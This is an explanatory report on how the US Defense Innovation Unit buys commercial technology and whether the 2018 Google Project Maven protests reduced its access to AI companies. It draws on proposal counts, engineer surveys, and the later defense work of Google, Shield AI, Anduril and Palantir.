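# The Defense Innovation Unit and Silicon Valley after the Google Project Maven protests

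## How DIU buys technology, and what happened at Google in 2018

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is an office of the US Department of Defense that looks for commercial technology with military uses, pays companies for trials, and helps the armed services buy what works. Its headquarters are in Mountain View, California, where Google is also based. Defense Secretary Ash Carter founded the office in 2015 as the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, and the Pentagon dropped "Experimental" from the name in August 2018. A few months earlier, thousands of Google employees had protested their company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google had decided to leave the program.

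A separate team under the Pentagon's top intelligence official ran Maven, not DIU. The two are easily confused because both were part of the Pentagon's efforts to work with Silicon Valley. *DIU says the relationship between DOD and Silicon Valley is just fine*, a FedScoop article, described repeated news stories in 2018 about an ideological showdown between the two sides. DIU lost nothing directly when Google left Maven. If the protests hurt DIU, they did so by making other companies less willing to sell to the military.

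### Why Carter opened an office in Silicon Valley

Carter announced DIUx in a lecture at Stanford University in April 2015. According to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*, he wanted the unit to scout for new technology, serve as a local contact for the rest of the department and, later, help startups find military work. He explained his reasoning more fully in a May 2016 speech, *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up* (Belfer Center). When he began his career in physics, most important technology came from America, and the government sponsored much of it. By 2016 far more of it was commercial, the technology base was global, and Russia and China were modernizing their forces to close the gap. Carter had also discovered that he was the first defense secretary to visit Silicon Valley in almost 20 years.

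Silicon Valley's estrangement from the Pentagon went back to the 1990s. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts, a new generation of technology companies found consumer markets so profitable that they had no reason to seek Pentagon work. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures then turned many of them against the government over surveillance.

The Pentagon had plenty of money, but the way it bought technology was a problem. Carter was asking Congress for nearly $72 billion for research and development, more than double what Intel, Apple and Google together had spent the year before. PBS's *How the Pentagon joins forces with Silicon Valley startups* explained that military procurement could take more time and staff than a small company could spare, and that a product could be obsolete before the contract came through. Raj Shah, a fighter pilot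 who had founded a startup, described sitting through his tenth meeting with a senior general and realizing how long things would take.

Carter put Shah in charge of DIUx in May 2016, after the first version of the office disappointed. In its first eight months, the staff had met more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and lined up funding for nearly two dozen projects, but Carter admitted that they fell short in how they dealt with companies and in their tools for buying. He brought in new managers, including a former head of operations at Google's research arm, had them report directly to him, and asked for $30 million. Axios' *Pentagon makes its Silicon Valley unit permanent* reports that some entrepreneurs still found the pace slow and that a congressional subcommittee wanted closer oversight of the spending.

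DIUx took bids under a standing invitation called the *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)*, which set out what the office could offer a company that did not need its money. DIUx promised a reply within about 30 days in most cases. It paid for trials without taking a share of the company. Payment terms were negotiable, as were intellectual property rights, which the government did not plan to own. Product teams would hear directly from the soldiers and analysts using their product, and a successful trial might lead to a much larger order.

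### One purchase from start to finish

A purchase begins when a military unit has a problem. DIU staff check for commercial products that might solve it, describe the problem in broad terms and post it on the office's website. The notice stays open for about ten business days, according to the Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How to work with U.S. DoD’s Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)*, a guide for Canadian exporters. Companies respond with a paper of up to five pages or a deck of up to 15 slides that covers the technology, the company's funding or revenue, and its plan for selling the product. This process is called a commercial solutions opening, and DIUx first used it in June 2016. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO)* (2026), the version in force since March, still has the page limits.

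DIU judges each paper without comparing it to the others, asking whether the idea fits the problem, whether it is technically sound and whether the company looks likely to survive. DIU's *2020 Annual Report* estimates that from five to more than 100 companies answer a notice, five to 20 get to pitch, and one to five receive a contract. During the pitch, which lasts about an hour, the company gives a rough price and schedule and names any limits it wants to place on the government's use of its intellectual property. DIU asks the finalists for a full written proposal only after the pitch, and the two sides then negotiate terms.

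DIU buys technology through other transaction agreements, which are contracts exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Each agreement pays for a prototype, which for DIU can mean a trial of an existing product. To qualify, the project must include a significant role for a nontraditional contractor, or the companies must normally pay a third of the cost. A contractor is legally nontraditional if it has held no defense contract subject to full federal cost accounting rules for at least a year, so it may still have worked for the Pentagon before. Of the 189 companies that had won DIU awards by the end of 2020, 165 were nontraditional, but only 65 had never worked for the Defense Department before.

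The average prototype ran for 13 months, and the military customer usually paid for most of it. DIU's own budget supplied $66 million of the $644.5 million committed to prototypes between June 2016 and December 2020.

The prospect of a production contract gives companies a reason to take part. If the prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the military can give the same company a production contract without holding a new competition, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Work With Us* page. Congress opened this route in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016; earlier law had allowed it only within tight limits on quantity and price. Without the change, a startup that had proved its product would have had to win a second competition, quite possibly against a large contractor with a department of bid writers. DIUx arranged its first production deal of this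 kind in October 2017, when the Army bought a service from the software company Tanium for managing the computers on Army networks.

The same feature worries critics. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that other transaction agreements are also a perfect vehicle for sweetheart deals. The concern has some force, because companies compete only at the early stage, based on a short paper and an hour's talk. The main check is the requirement of a successful trial, which many projects did not get past in DIU's first years. By the end of 2020, about 43 percent of projects had produced at least one transition, DIU's word for a prototype that leads to a follow-on contract or that a military customer takes over. Half of those transitions were production agreements like the one the Army signed with Tanium.

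The process was also slower than advertised. *Defense Innovation Unit* (2021), a page from the Department of War (the Trump administration's newer name for the Defense Department), advertises awards in as few as 60 to 90 days. DIU's average was 127 days in 2019 and 149 in 2020.

### Who ran Maven, and what DIUx had to do with it

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, created Maven in April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software to detect and classify objects in the footage and alert the analysts, first in support of the campaign against the Islamic State. He put the team under the under secretary of defense for intelligence, had it report to him, and assigned DIUx no role.

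The people behind Maven also scouted for technology themselves. Before the program formally existed, a colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run it day to day, went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a demonstration model (Kraus 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

The documented link between DIUx and Maven is thin, and there is no sign that DIUx brought Google in. DIUx was one of three sponsors of a Maven industry day in Maryland on October 24, 2017, which drew more than 100 companies, according to Pellerin's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*. Google had won its place on the program the month before. Other offices handled the contracting. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covers four contracts and a cooperative agreement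 from September 2018 to February 2020. For all five, the Maven team worked with the Army Research Laboratory and an Army contracting center at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. DIUx's contracting partner was a different Army office, in New Jersey, and DIU could not award agreements itself until November 2018. Three of the four Maven contracts went to ECS Federal, a Virginia technology firm that had been Maven's main support contractor since September 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Records like these would not show informal advice from DIUx staff, so DIUx may have given some technical help.

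### The protest at Google

A report by Gizmodo and The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting* (2018) revealed Google's role in Project Maven on March 6, 2018. Google's name had not been public because the company was a subcontractor to ECS Federal.

Google said its software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" uses. That was a defensible description of the code, which marked objects in video so that a human could decide what to do next, but it omitted what the humans were deciding. The Intercept reported that companies bidding on Maven knew the analysts' work would help direct bombing strikes. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her 2026 book, Katrina Manson writes that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. Google's task went beyond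 labeling. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor also hoped for a map display that would show AI detections alongside other intelligence, a sort of Google Earth for war. She called the campaigners' worries well founded, though most of the evidence for them was secret in 2018.

In early April, an internal letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reached the press with more than 3,000 signatures, a number that later rose to about 4,000. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the core of the letter. The signers held that Google should not be in the business of war and could not pass the moral responsibility for its technology on to others. They also argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent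 when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. They wanted Google to cancel the project at once, and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

About a dozen employees resigned that spring, and more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. The following week Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" (Google dropped that commitment in 2025).

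The signers got less than they had asked for. Google completed the contract, and Kraus reports that its algorithms supported Maven's work in Afghanistan until the end. Pichai said from the start that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. In March 2019 Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another firm would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

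In October 2018, Google withdrew from the bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked the government certifications for parts of the job. Because the missing certifications had nothing to do with the protest, JEDI is a weaker example of the employees' influence than Maven.

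Work, by then at a consulting firm, was the protesters' most prominent critic. The Intercept (2018) quoted him as saying they had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the 2021 withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that better AI would have recognized them. That claim is hard to believe as stated. Kraus notes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms for a while after the company left the project. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract replied that people always say the technology will save lives and don't really specify how.

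### Why the pressure worked

The protest was small. The signers made up less than 5 percent of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a dozen resignations would be unremarkable in a normal month. But Google's managers had wanted to keep the work. They played it down to staff as a $9 million contract while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year, so they probably would not have let it lapse for business reasons alone.

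The most likely explanation for Google's decision is the one the signers gave in their letter, that the work would make it harder to recruit engineers. Engineers who could build systems like these were scarce in 2018 and could easily find work elsewhere. Cukor had run into the same scarcity as a customer. He wanted to work with DeepMind, Google's most celebrated AI laboratory, but could not get a reply. He also failed to interest the research group Google Brain, and ended up with the cloud division, which was looking for customers. For Google, even $250 million a year was not worth trouble recruiting the people its main business depended on. The academics' letter added to that risk, since universities trained those recruits. Google declined to explain its decision at the time, so any account of how much weight its executives gave to talent, reputation or conscience is an inference.

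Google's culture also helped the protest. Its founders had encouraged employees to speak up on difficult subjects, and staff had internal forums for doing so. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Los Angeles Times that almost all the Google employees he had talked to about Maven were alarmed by it or opposed it. He thought that workers at Amazon or Microsoft might well feel the same, but that Google was better at letting its employees speak out. He also doubted that selling the military ordinary cloud services for its internal engineering would have caused such a backlash.

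### Amazon and Microsoft

Employees at other companies also protested in 2018, but often over work for law enforcement rather than the military. Amazon employees objected to the sale of facial recognition software to police forces. Employees at Microsoft and the consulting firm Deloitte objected to work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations. Counting these protests as resistance to the Pentagon overstates how far the Maven protest spread.

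Microsoft also faced objections to military work from its employees. In October 2018 one group published an anonymous letter urging the company not to bid on JEDI, and in February 2019 another asked it to cancel a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Management refused both times. Brad Smith, the company's president, had said in October, a few weeks after Google left the JEDI bidding, that Microsoft would keep selling to the Defense Department because a company that withdrew would have less say in how the military used the technology.

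## Did the protests reduce DIU's access to AI companies?

The protests do not seem to have reduced DIU's access to AI companies much. Microsoft stayed in the bidding for JEDI and won the contract in October 2019, Google itself was working for DIU by 2020, and companies sent DIU more proposals every year after the protests. Some AI companies, or their best engineers, may still have quietly stayed away, and the available figures would not show it.

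### What Pentagon officials made of it

Capt. Sean Heritage, DIU's Navy lead and for a time its acting head, told FedScoop in the summer of 2018 that the Maven dispute was "really a non-story". He compared it with his early experience of Silicon Valley about four years before, when he worked with the director of the National Security Agency. Snowden's disclosures were still recent, and companies were very reluctant to publicly admit any relationship with the Pentagon. He said the difference by 2018 was "night and day" and that more companies were willing to do business each time DIU posted a notice.

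Heritage's memory of the Snowden years fits other accounts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) published the recollections of the NSA's first chief risk officer, who saw a divide between how the agency viewed itself and how the technology industry viewed it. A 2016 study by CNAS and the Copia Institute had already found the relationship strained and adversarial, two years before the Google protest letter. Heritage was hardly neutral, since his office's job was to win over these companies. But he was talking mainly about startups, and he was well placed to know whether they were responding to his office.

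Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense who oversaw DIU, was less cheerful but not alarmed. C4ISRNET's *Why wasn't the Pentagon's tech guru surprised by Google Maven pushback?* quotes him as saying that he had worked in Silicon Valley and knew that many people there, unlike him, did not put national security first. He considered the argument a sign of a healthy democracy.

Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, who had led Maven, took Google's departure more seriously. By November 2019 he was running the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon's office for spreading AI through the military. In FedScoop's *Google's departure from Project Maven was a 'little bit of a canary'*, he blamed a lack of openness on both sides for letting "wild stories" about the project take hold. Some Google engineers who worked on Maven had felt ostracized by their colleagues. Shanahan thought that if the break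 had to come, it was better then than on the verge of a war.

Michael Brown, DIU's director, made a similar point two years later at the Aspen Security Forum, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021). He said the protesters had caught Google's managers unprepared. He also said the Pentagon was partly to blame because it could have been more outspoken about why Maven mattered, explaining that the software spared analysts from staring at pixels and might help avoid civilian deaths.

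Shanahan and Brown both described a failure of communication, an explanation that is only partly convincing. Shanahan insisted that Maven was "not a weapons project", but targeting had been part of the plan from the start, and a franker account would have confirmed what the signers feared. Josh Marcuse, who ran the staff of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, seems to have understood this better. He told Defense News that the protesting engineers expected the Pentagon to call a project humanitarian and then use it for targeting or surveillance, and that they were clever enough to see through it.

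Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) gives the harshest assessment, saying that the break with Google set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI. The break may well have set back Maven, which lost a supplier whose work Shanahan had liked, although Amazon and Microsoft later took Google's place. In these remarks, Griffin, Shanahan and Brown did not name any company that had stopped dealing with DIU.

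### The proposal counts

If companies had turned against the Pentagon, DIU should have received fewer proposals in response to its notices. DIU's *Annual Report FY 2022* (2023) counts proposals by federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Its *FY 2023 Annual Report* and *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025), congressional testimony by DIU's next director, Beck, extend the count to 2024.

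| Fiscal year | Proposals received | Prototype contracts awarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from June) | 275 | 12 |
| 2017 | 282 | 47 |
| 2018 | 310 | 35 |
| 2019 | 425 | 57 |
| 2020 | 1,016 | 56 |
| 2021 | 1,116 | 72 |
| 2022 | 1,636 | 81 |
| 2023 | 1,768 | 90 |
| 2024 | 2,436 | 81 |

News of Google's role in Maven broke about five months into fiscal 2018, so that year includes time both before and after the protests. In fiscal 2019, the first full year after them, proposals rose by 37 percent.

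DIU's earlier reports counted proposals by calendar year, so combining them with the fiscal-year counts gives an estimate for late 2018. DIU received 971 proposals from June 2016 through December 2018, 466 in 2019 and 944 in 2020. Subtracting the fiscal-year counts through September 2018 from the 971 leaves about 104 proposals for October to December 2018, the quarter in which Google pulled out of the JEDI bidding, compared with an average of about 78 per quarter in fiscal 2018. This assumes that DIU counted proposals the same way in both sets of reports, and a single popular notice could change a quarterly figure considerably, but there is no sign that proposals collapsed.

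DIU's prototype contracts fell from 47 to 35 in fiscal 2018. Its own limited capacity is a more likely reason than a shortage of bidders. DIU received almost nine proposals for every contract that year, compared with six the year before. But it still relied on other offices to sign its agreements, and awards took an average of 187 days between mid-2016 and the end of 2018, according to Federal News Network.

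Some of the later growth came from DIU posting more notices, 23 in 2020, up from 17 in 2019. But the average number of proposals per notice also rose, from 27 in 2019 to 41 in 2020, 43 in fiscal 2021, 54 in fiscal 2023 and about 90 in fiscal 2024.

DIU was also becoming a better customer. It got its own contracting authority, made awards faster in 2019, and received a 2020 budget of $70 million, 55 percent more than the year before. Annual prototype funding roughly doubled from $98 million in 2019 to $192.6 million in 2020, according to Acquisition Talk's *Highlights from Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 annual report* (2022). Awards slowed again in 2020 but proposals kept coming, so money probably mattered more than speed. This fits Olney's argument in *The Rift Between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon Is Economic, Not Moral* (2019).

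However, proposals might have risen even faster without the protests, and there is no way to observe how many DIU would have received in that case.

The counts are also a poor measure of DIU's access to AI companies in particular. Of the 360 prototype contracts DIU awarded through September 2022, only 41 were in its AI portfolio, worth $113.9 million out of $1.2 billion. Another 132 were for autonomy, which covers drones and other unmanned vehicles and often involves AI, but a company that builds aircraft can't replace one that trains models. A fall in proposals from AI companies could easily go unnoticed in a total that also includes satellites, batteries and radios.

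A retreat by Silicon Valley could be hidden in the same way, since DIU was also looking for companies elsewhere. In fiscal 2022 it opened an office in Chicago and held events in four states, after which proposals from North Carolina rose by 700 percent. California companies still kept winning awards, and their cumulative total rose from 91 at the end of 2020 to 160 by September 2023.

The most serious problem with counting proposals to DIU is that the count omits companies that never bid, such as laboratories that have ruled out military work. A proposal is only a few pages long, so sending one shows little more than interest. A simple count also gives the loss of a company like Google the same weight as the loss of a five-person startup.

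DIU kept finding companies that were new to military work after the protests. In 2019 it added 33 vendors from outside the Pentagon's usual base, according to FedScoop's *DIU's innovation efforts continue to expand, annual report shows*. Companies that had never worked for the Defense Department made up 34 percent of DIU's awardees by the end of 2020, 39 percent by September 2022 and 38 percent a year later. Beck put the share at about a third in 2025. These shares are cumulative, and none dates from before the protests, so they cannot show a change in 2018.

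DIU had more willing companies than it could use. Acquisition Talk calculates that about 13 percent of proposals won a prototype contract in fiscal 2019 and about 6 percent in fiscal 2021. By fiscal 2024 the figure was close to 3 percent. Because DIU rejected so many proposals, it could do without most of the companies that stayed away. It would miss only those with technology that nobody else could offer, and in 2018 Google's AI laboratories were among the few that might have had such technology.

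More recent numbers are scarce. DIU's current director, West, told Congress in May that companies in all 50 states had sent submissions, but gave no annual count (*Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, 2026).

### What AI engineers told the surveys

Google probably gave in because it feared losing engineers, so engineers' views matter separately from their employers' bids. In the spring of 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, emailed a survey to about 4,000 people with AI skills who worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas (Aiken, Kagan and Page, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, 2020). Only 160 replied, or 4 percent. Of those asked about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and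 less than a quarter felt negative. Respondents on the West Coast were no more hostile than those on the East Coast.

The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one imaginary contract and said whether they would work on it. When the job was predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing, and 81 percent were willing when the same work was done with allies abroad. When the job was augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat, much like the contract Microsoft's employees had protested a year earlier, only 42 percent were willing. The groups were tiny (the 42 percent was eight people out of 19), but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

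In answer to an open-ended question about the best reason to refuse Pentagon work, 59 percent of respondents mentioned causing harm. But few would have done what Google's employees did. Asked how they would respond if their company bid on a battlefield contract, they most often said they would avoid working on it themselves. Public protest, resignation and speaking out publicly were the least popular options. Such refusals to work on a military project could deprive it of good engineers without producing a petition or changing the number of bids. An executive at Pivotal, a software company that had recently begun taking on defense projects, told Defense News that the company had the same divisions as Google and had already drawn up a plan for handling employees with moral objections.

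The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021 and received 1,178 replies from software engineers. The Pentagon paid for it, according to the Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. One reason for the study, according to Ryseff's plan in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, was that employee activism had directly affected the department. Most respondents were comfortable with a wide range of military uses of AI, but CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* reports that 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. Even at three large software companies, whose respondents were the most likely to resemble Google's workforce, a third or more were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study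 Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, so a majority there may not have been.

RAND's response rate was 1.1 percent, and people with strong feelings about the military may have been more or less likely than others to answer either survey. Neither survey had a baseline from before 2018, so they cannot show whether the protests changed anyone's mind. Both are also old, and more recent polling, such as ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), has asked the general public instead. Engineers' opinions may also count for less than they did. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune (2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers' influence over their employers.

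### Google comes back

The survey answers suggest that engineers objected more to particular uses of their work than to the Pentagon as a customer. Google's management made the same distinction. In November 2019 Kent Walker shared a stage with Shanahan and described leaving Maven as a decision about "a discrete contract". By then, according to Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department*, the company was working with Shanahan's center on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, and with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on making AI more robust. It was also seeking the certifications required to host classified data, but Walker ruled out work on weapons.

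DIU benefited from this directly. By 2020, Google was testing a secure cloud gateway for the office, a system to protect military users' connections to commercial cloud services. Google had therefore become a DIU supplier within about two years of the protest, though it was providing security software rather than the kind of AI sought for Maven.

In 2021 the Pentagon canceled JEDI after a long legal fight and planned a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which several companies would share. Google sought the contract. Brown said its managers were "excited" to be back, and he gave mostly commercial reasons. He said they saw a huge business opportunity that Microsoft and Amazon were already pursuing, and that Google had not gone through the Pentagon's certifications "just for show". In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

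Some employees did object to the customer. The Alphabet Workers Union, which had about 800 members, promised to fight the cloud contract and win again. But the evidence for mass opposition to cloud work is weaker than it looks, partly because Carpenter (2021), in the Fortune article *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*, writes that 4,000 employees had signed a petition against the earlier cloud contract, when they had actually signed the Maven letter. Brown's claim that Google's veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters is also about the Maven signers. Carpenter puts the signers at roughly 4 percent of the workforce and veterans and serving members of the military at about 5 percent, but notes that some veterans might oppose the work too.

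The distinction between customer and use is also harder to maintain for cloud computing than Walker suggested. A cloud service can run payroll or a targeting program, and the supplier may not know which. Google had already faced this problem when Maven's next contractor used Google's cloud.

### The Responsible AI Guidelines

DIU tried to address the distrust in November 2021 by publishing its Responsible AI Guidelines for companies working on its AI projects. The Pentagon had adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, based on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board. The guidelines turned those principles into questions for a company and its military customer to work through while planning, building and deploying a system, such as who might be harmed if it failed. A press report reposted by OODA Loop linked the effort to Maven, saying the Pentagon knew it had a trust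 problem and needed to fix it to keep its access to the latest AI.

There is little evidence that the guidelines won many people over. The closest test comes from Aiken and colleagues, who asked about the principles behind the guidelines a few months after those principles were adopted. Two-thirds of respondents had never heard of the principles. After being offered a link to the text, more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work for the Pentagon, though nearly all the others said they were more willing.

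The guidelines may have reassured engineers who worried about unreliable or biased systems, and just over 40 percent of respondents had said that stronger commitments on safety or privacy would make them more willing. The guidelines offered less to people who objected to the mission, because a contractor can follow every step and still build something that helps direct an air strike. They also can't explain the rise in companies' interest, since proposals to DIU had more than doubled in fiscal 2020, over a year before the guidelines came out.

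## How defense-focused startups gained ground

Palantir (founded in 2003), Shield AI (2015) and Anduril (2017) all predate the 2018 protests at Google. Palantir had been selling data analysis software to national security agencies since 2008, and Shield AI already had a contract through DIUx. At most, the protests helped companies that were already in the defense business.

### What the protests added

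The clearest opening was on Maven itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as the companies that continued the work after Google left. They cannot all have replaced Google directly, since Anthropic did not exist until 2021. Palantir's part became the most important. It built the Maven Smart System, the software most Maven users now see, which combines data on everything from the weather to troop locations. Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, had hoped to get a similar map display from Google. Google's departure left room for Palantir, but Palantir had a decade of intelligence work behind it and might well have won the job anyway.

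The startups may also have gained recruits. Many of the AI professionals in CSET's 2020 survey felt positive about Pentagon-funded work, and a company that openly sells to the military is an obvious place for them to apply. Such a company is also less likely to hire people who will later object to military work. But there is no good count of engineers who left Google, or turned down jobs there, because they wanted to do military work.

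The startups sold themselves as willing to help the military when the rest of Silicon Valley was not. The 2018 Maven protest at Google gave them a new example for an argument they were already making. Palantir's founders had long criticized their peers for caring more about cat videos than about defending democracy. Christian Brose, a former Senate staff director who is now Anduril's chief strategy officer, has written that when Apple refused to unlock a dead gunman's phone for the FBI in 2016, Washington took it as more evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious". Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, traces the split back to a 1993 dinner at which the Pentagon warned contractors to expect deep cuts.

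### Shield AI and Anduril

Shield AI is one startup that DIU helped early. On August 24, 2016, about 18 months before Google's role in Maven became public, the company received $1 million for a nine-month trial with Naval Special Warfare Command, according to SAM Daily's *DIUx Prototype Project* (2016). Its small drone could explore the inside of a building by itself. DIU's *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone* explains that the drone sent back live video and a map so that soldiers would know more about a building before clearing it. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, shows that the government extended the agreement to April 2022 and committed $22.2 million to it.

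Shield AI has since moved into larger aircraft. Its Hivemind software replaces a human pilot. In June, Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force award for getting several aircraft to work together under human supervision. Hivemind also flies on the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat aircraft made by Anduril. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Shield AI had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, more than double its previous one, and expected at least $540 million in revenue in 2026. DIU's $22 million is far less, but the first million arrived when the company was about a year old.

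Anduril's work with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) began with defending bases against drones. By 2020 the two were working with US Special Operations Command on a prototype that used AI to combine radar, radio sensors, cameras and interceptors. In July 2021 DIU signed a five-year production agreement worth up to $99 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril Nabs DIU ‘Service’ Contract For Counter-Drone AI* (2021). Military bases would pay an annual fee, and Anduril would choose the equipment and update its Lattice software as the threat changed. Acquisition Talk reports that customers committed $35 million within 90 days.

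Special Operations Command awarded Anduril a much larger contract in January 2022, choosing it from 12 bidders to integrate the command's counter-drone systems. The contract allowed spending of up to $967.6 million over ten years, but the command committed only $1.1 million on the day of the award. HigherGov shows about $1 billion committed so far, roughly the maximum, though the contract runs to 2032.

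DIU (2023) cites this as the largest example of revenue that its projects "catalyzed" elsewhere in the Pentagon. That seems partly fair. Anduril had been testing its system with the same command, which must have helped, but it still had to beat 11 other companies in a competition that DIU did not run.

DIU kept buying from Anduril after that. In September 2025, it picked Anduril as one of two companies to develop interceptors against larger drones (DIU, 2025). The next month, after a competition, the Army and DIU chose Anduril's fire control system, which directs weapons at incoming drones (Ames, 2025, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*). The Army has also merged more than 120 purchases from Anduril into a single contract that runs to 2036. The first order, for counter-drone software, was worth about $87 million, according to Inside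 Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Army Enterprise Contract with Anduril Positions Lattice as Core Platform*.

### Palantir's route around DIU

DIU does not appear to have played a part in Palantir's rise. The company's early government backer was In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment arm, which put in about $2 million. Palantir's breakthrough with the Army came from a lawsuit.

In 2016 the Army wanted a contractor to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system. Palantir argued that its existing software was close enough to what the Army needed. It first protested to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and then sued under a 1990s law requiring the Pentagon to look for commercial products before building its own. Palantir won, and the Army later chose it over Raytheon for the first order, according to MuckRock's *Army names Silicon Valley’s data mining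 company Palantir to lead battlefield intelligence*. Raytheon said the order was for a relatively small number of systems and that it would compete for the rest. The case also mattered to other startups because it showed that a company could enforce a rule the Army had been ignoring.

Palantir's work on Maven also grew through other offices. In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Palantir a production contract with a first order of $153 million and room for up to $480 million over five years. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the contract would extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. In late July 2025 the Army announced that it was combining dozens of purchases into one agreement with Palantir worth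 up to $10 billion, which Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025) calls the largest known cap on any Palantir contract.

On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in a memo that Maven Smart System become a program of record, which would give it its own regular place in the Pentagon's budget. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year in September. The memo's stated reason was to provide stable funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the system in fiscal 2027. By September, more than 100,000 people were using it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

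Palantir and Anduril also work together. That same month the Army ordered eight of their TITAN mobile intelligence stations for a combined $192 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026).

### What a small award is worth to investors

A $1 million contract funds a team of engineers only briefly, but it shows investors that a military unit has a problem, has seen what else is on the market and is willing to pay to try this company's product. A successful trial can also lead to a production contract, which investors want more because it brings in revenue every year. In a January 2023 memo, DIU described production contracts as investors' true measure of whether the Pentagon is serious about working with new companies.

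Private investment in defense technology has certainly grown, but the published figures measure different things.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $27 billion in 2024, $49 billion in 2025 | PitchBook | Venture capital invested in defense technology |
| $230 million in 2016, $86 billion in 2025 | Silicon Valley Defense Group | Private investment in the 100 top-ranked private defense firms |
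| $68 billion by September 2023 | DIU | Private investment that DIU says its prototypes attracted |
| $19.1 billion by September 2023 | DIU | Private capital behind companies that won follow-on contracts |

The first two rows come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The 100 firms in the second row supposedly received more in 2025 than PitchBook found in the whole field, so the two totals cannot cover the same money. The list includes companies backed by private equity as well as venture capital. If it is a recent list applied to earlier years, part of the growth also comes from how the firms were chosen, because some of today's leading firms were tiny or did not exist in 2016.

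The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) figures provide little evidence of how much private investment DIU caused. Its 2023 memo lists each company's private investment as of its last funding round, which could include money raised before DIU became involved or for civilian products. Shield AI would probably have raised some money without DIU, but how much is unknown.

### Why many prototypes go no further

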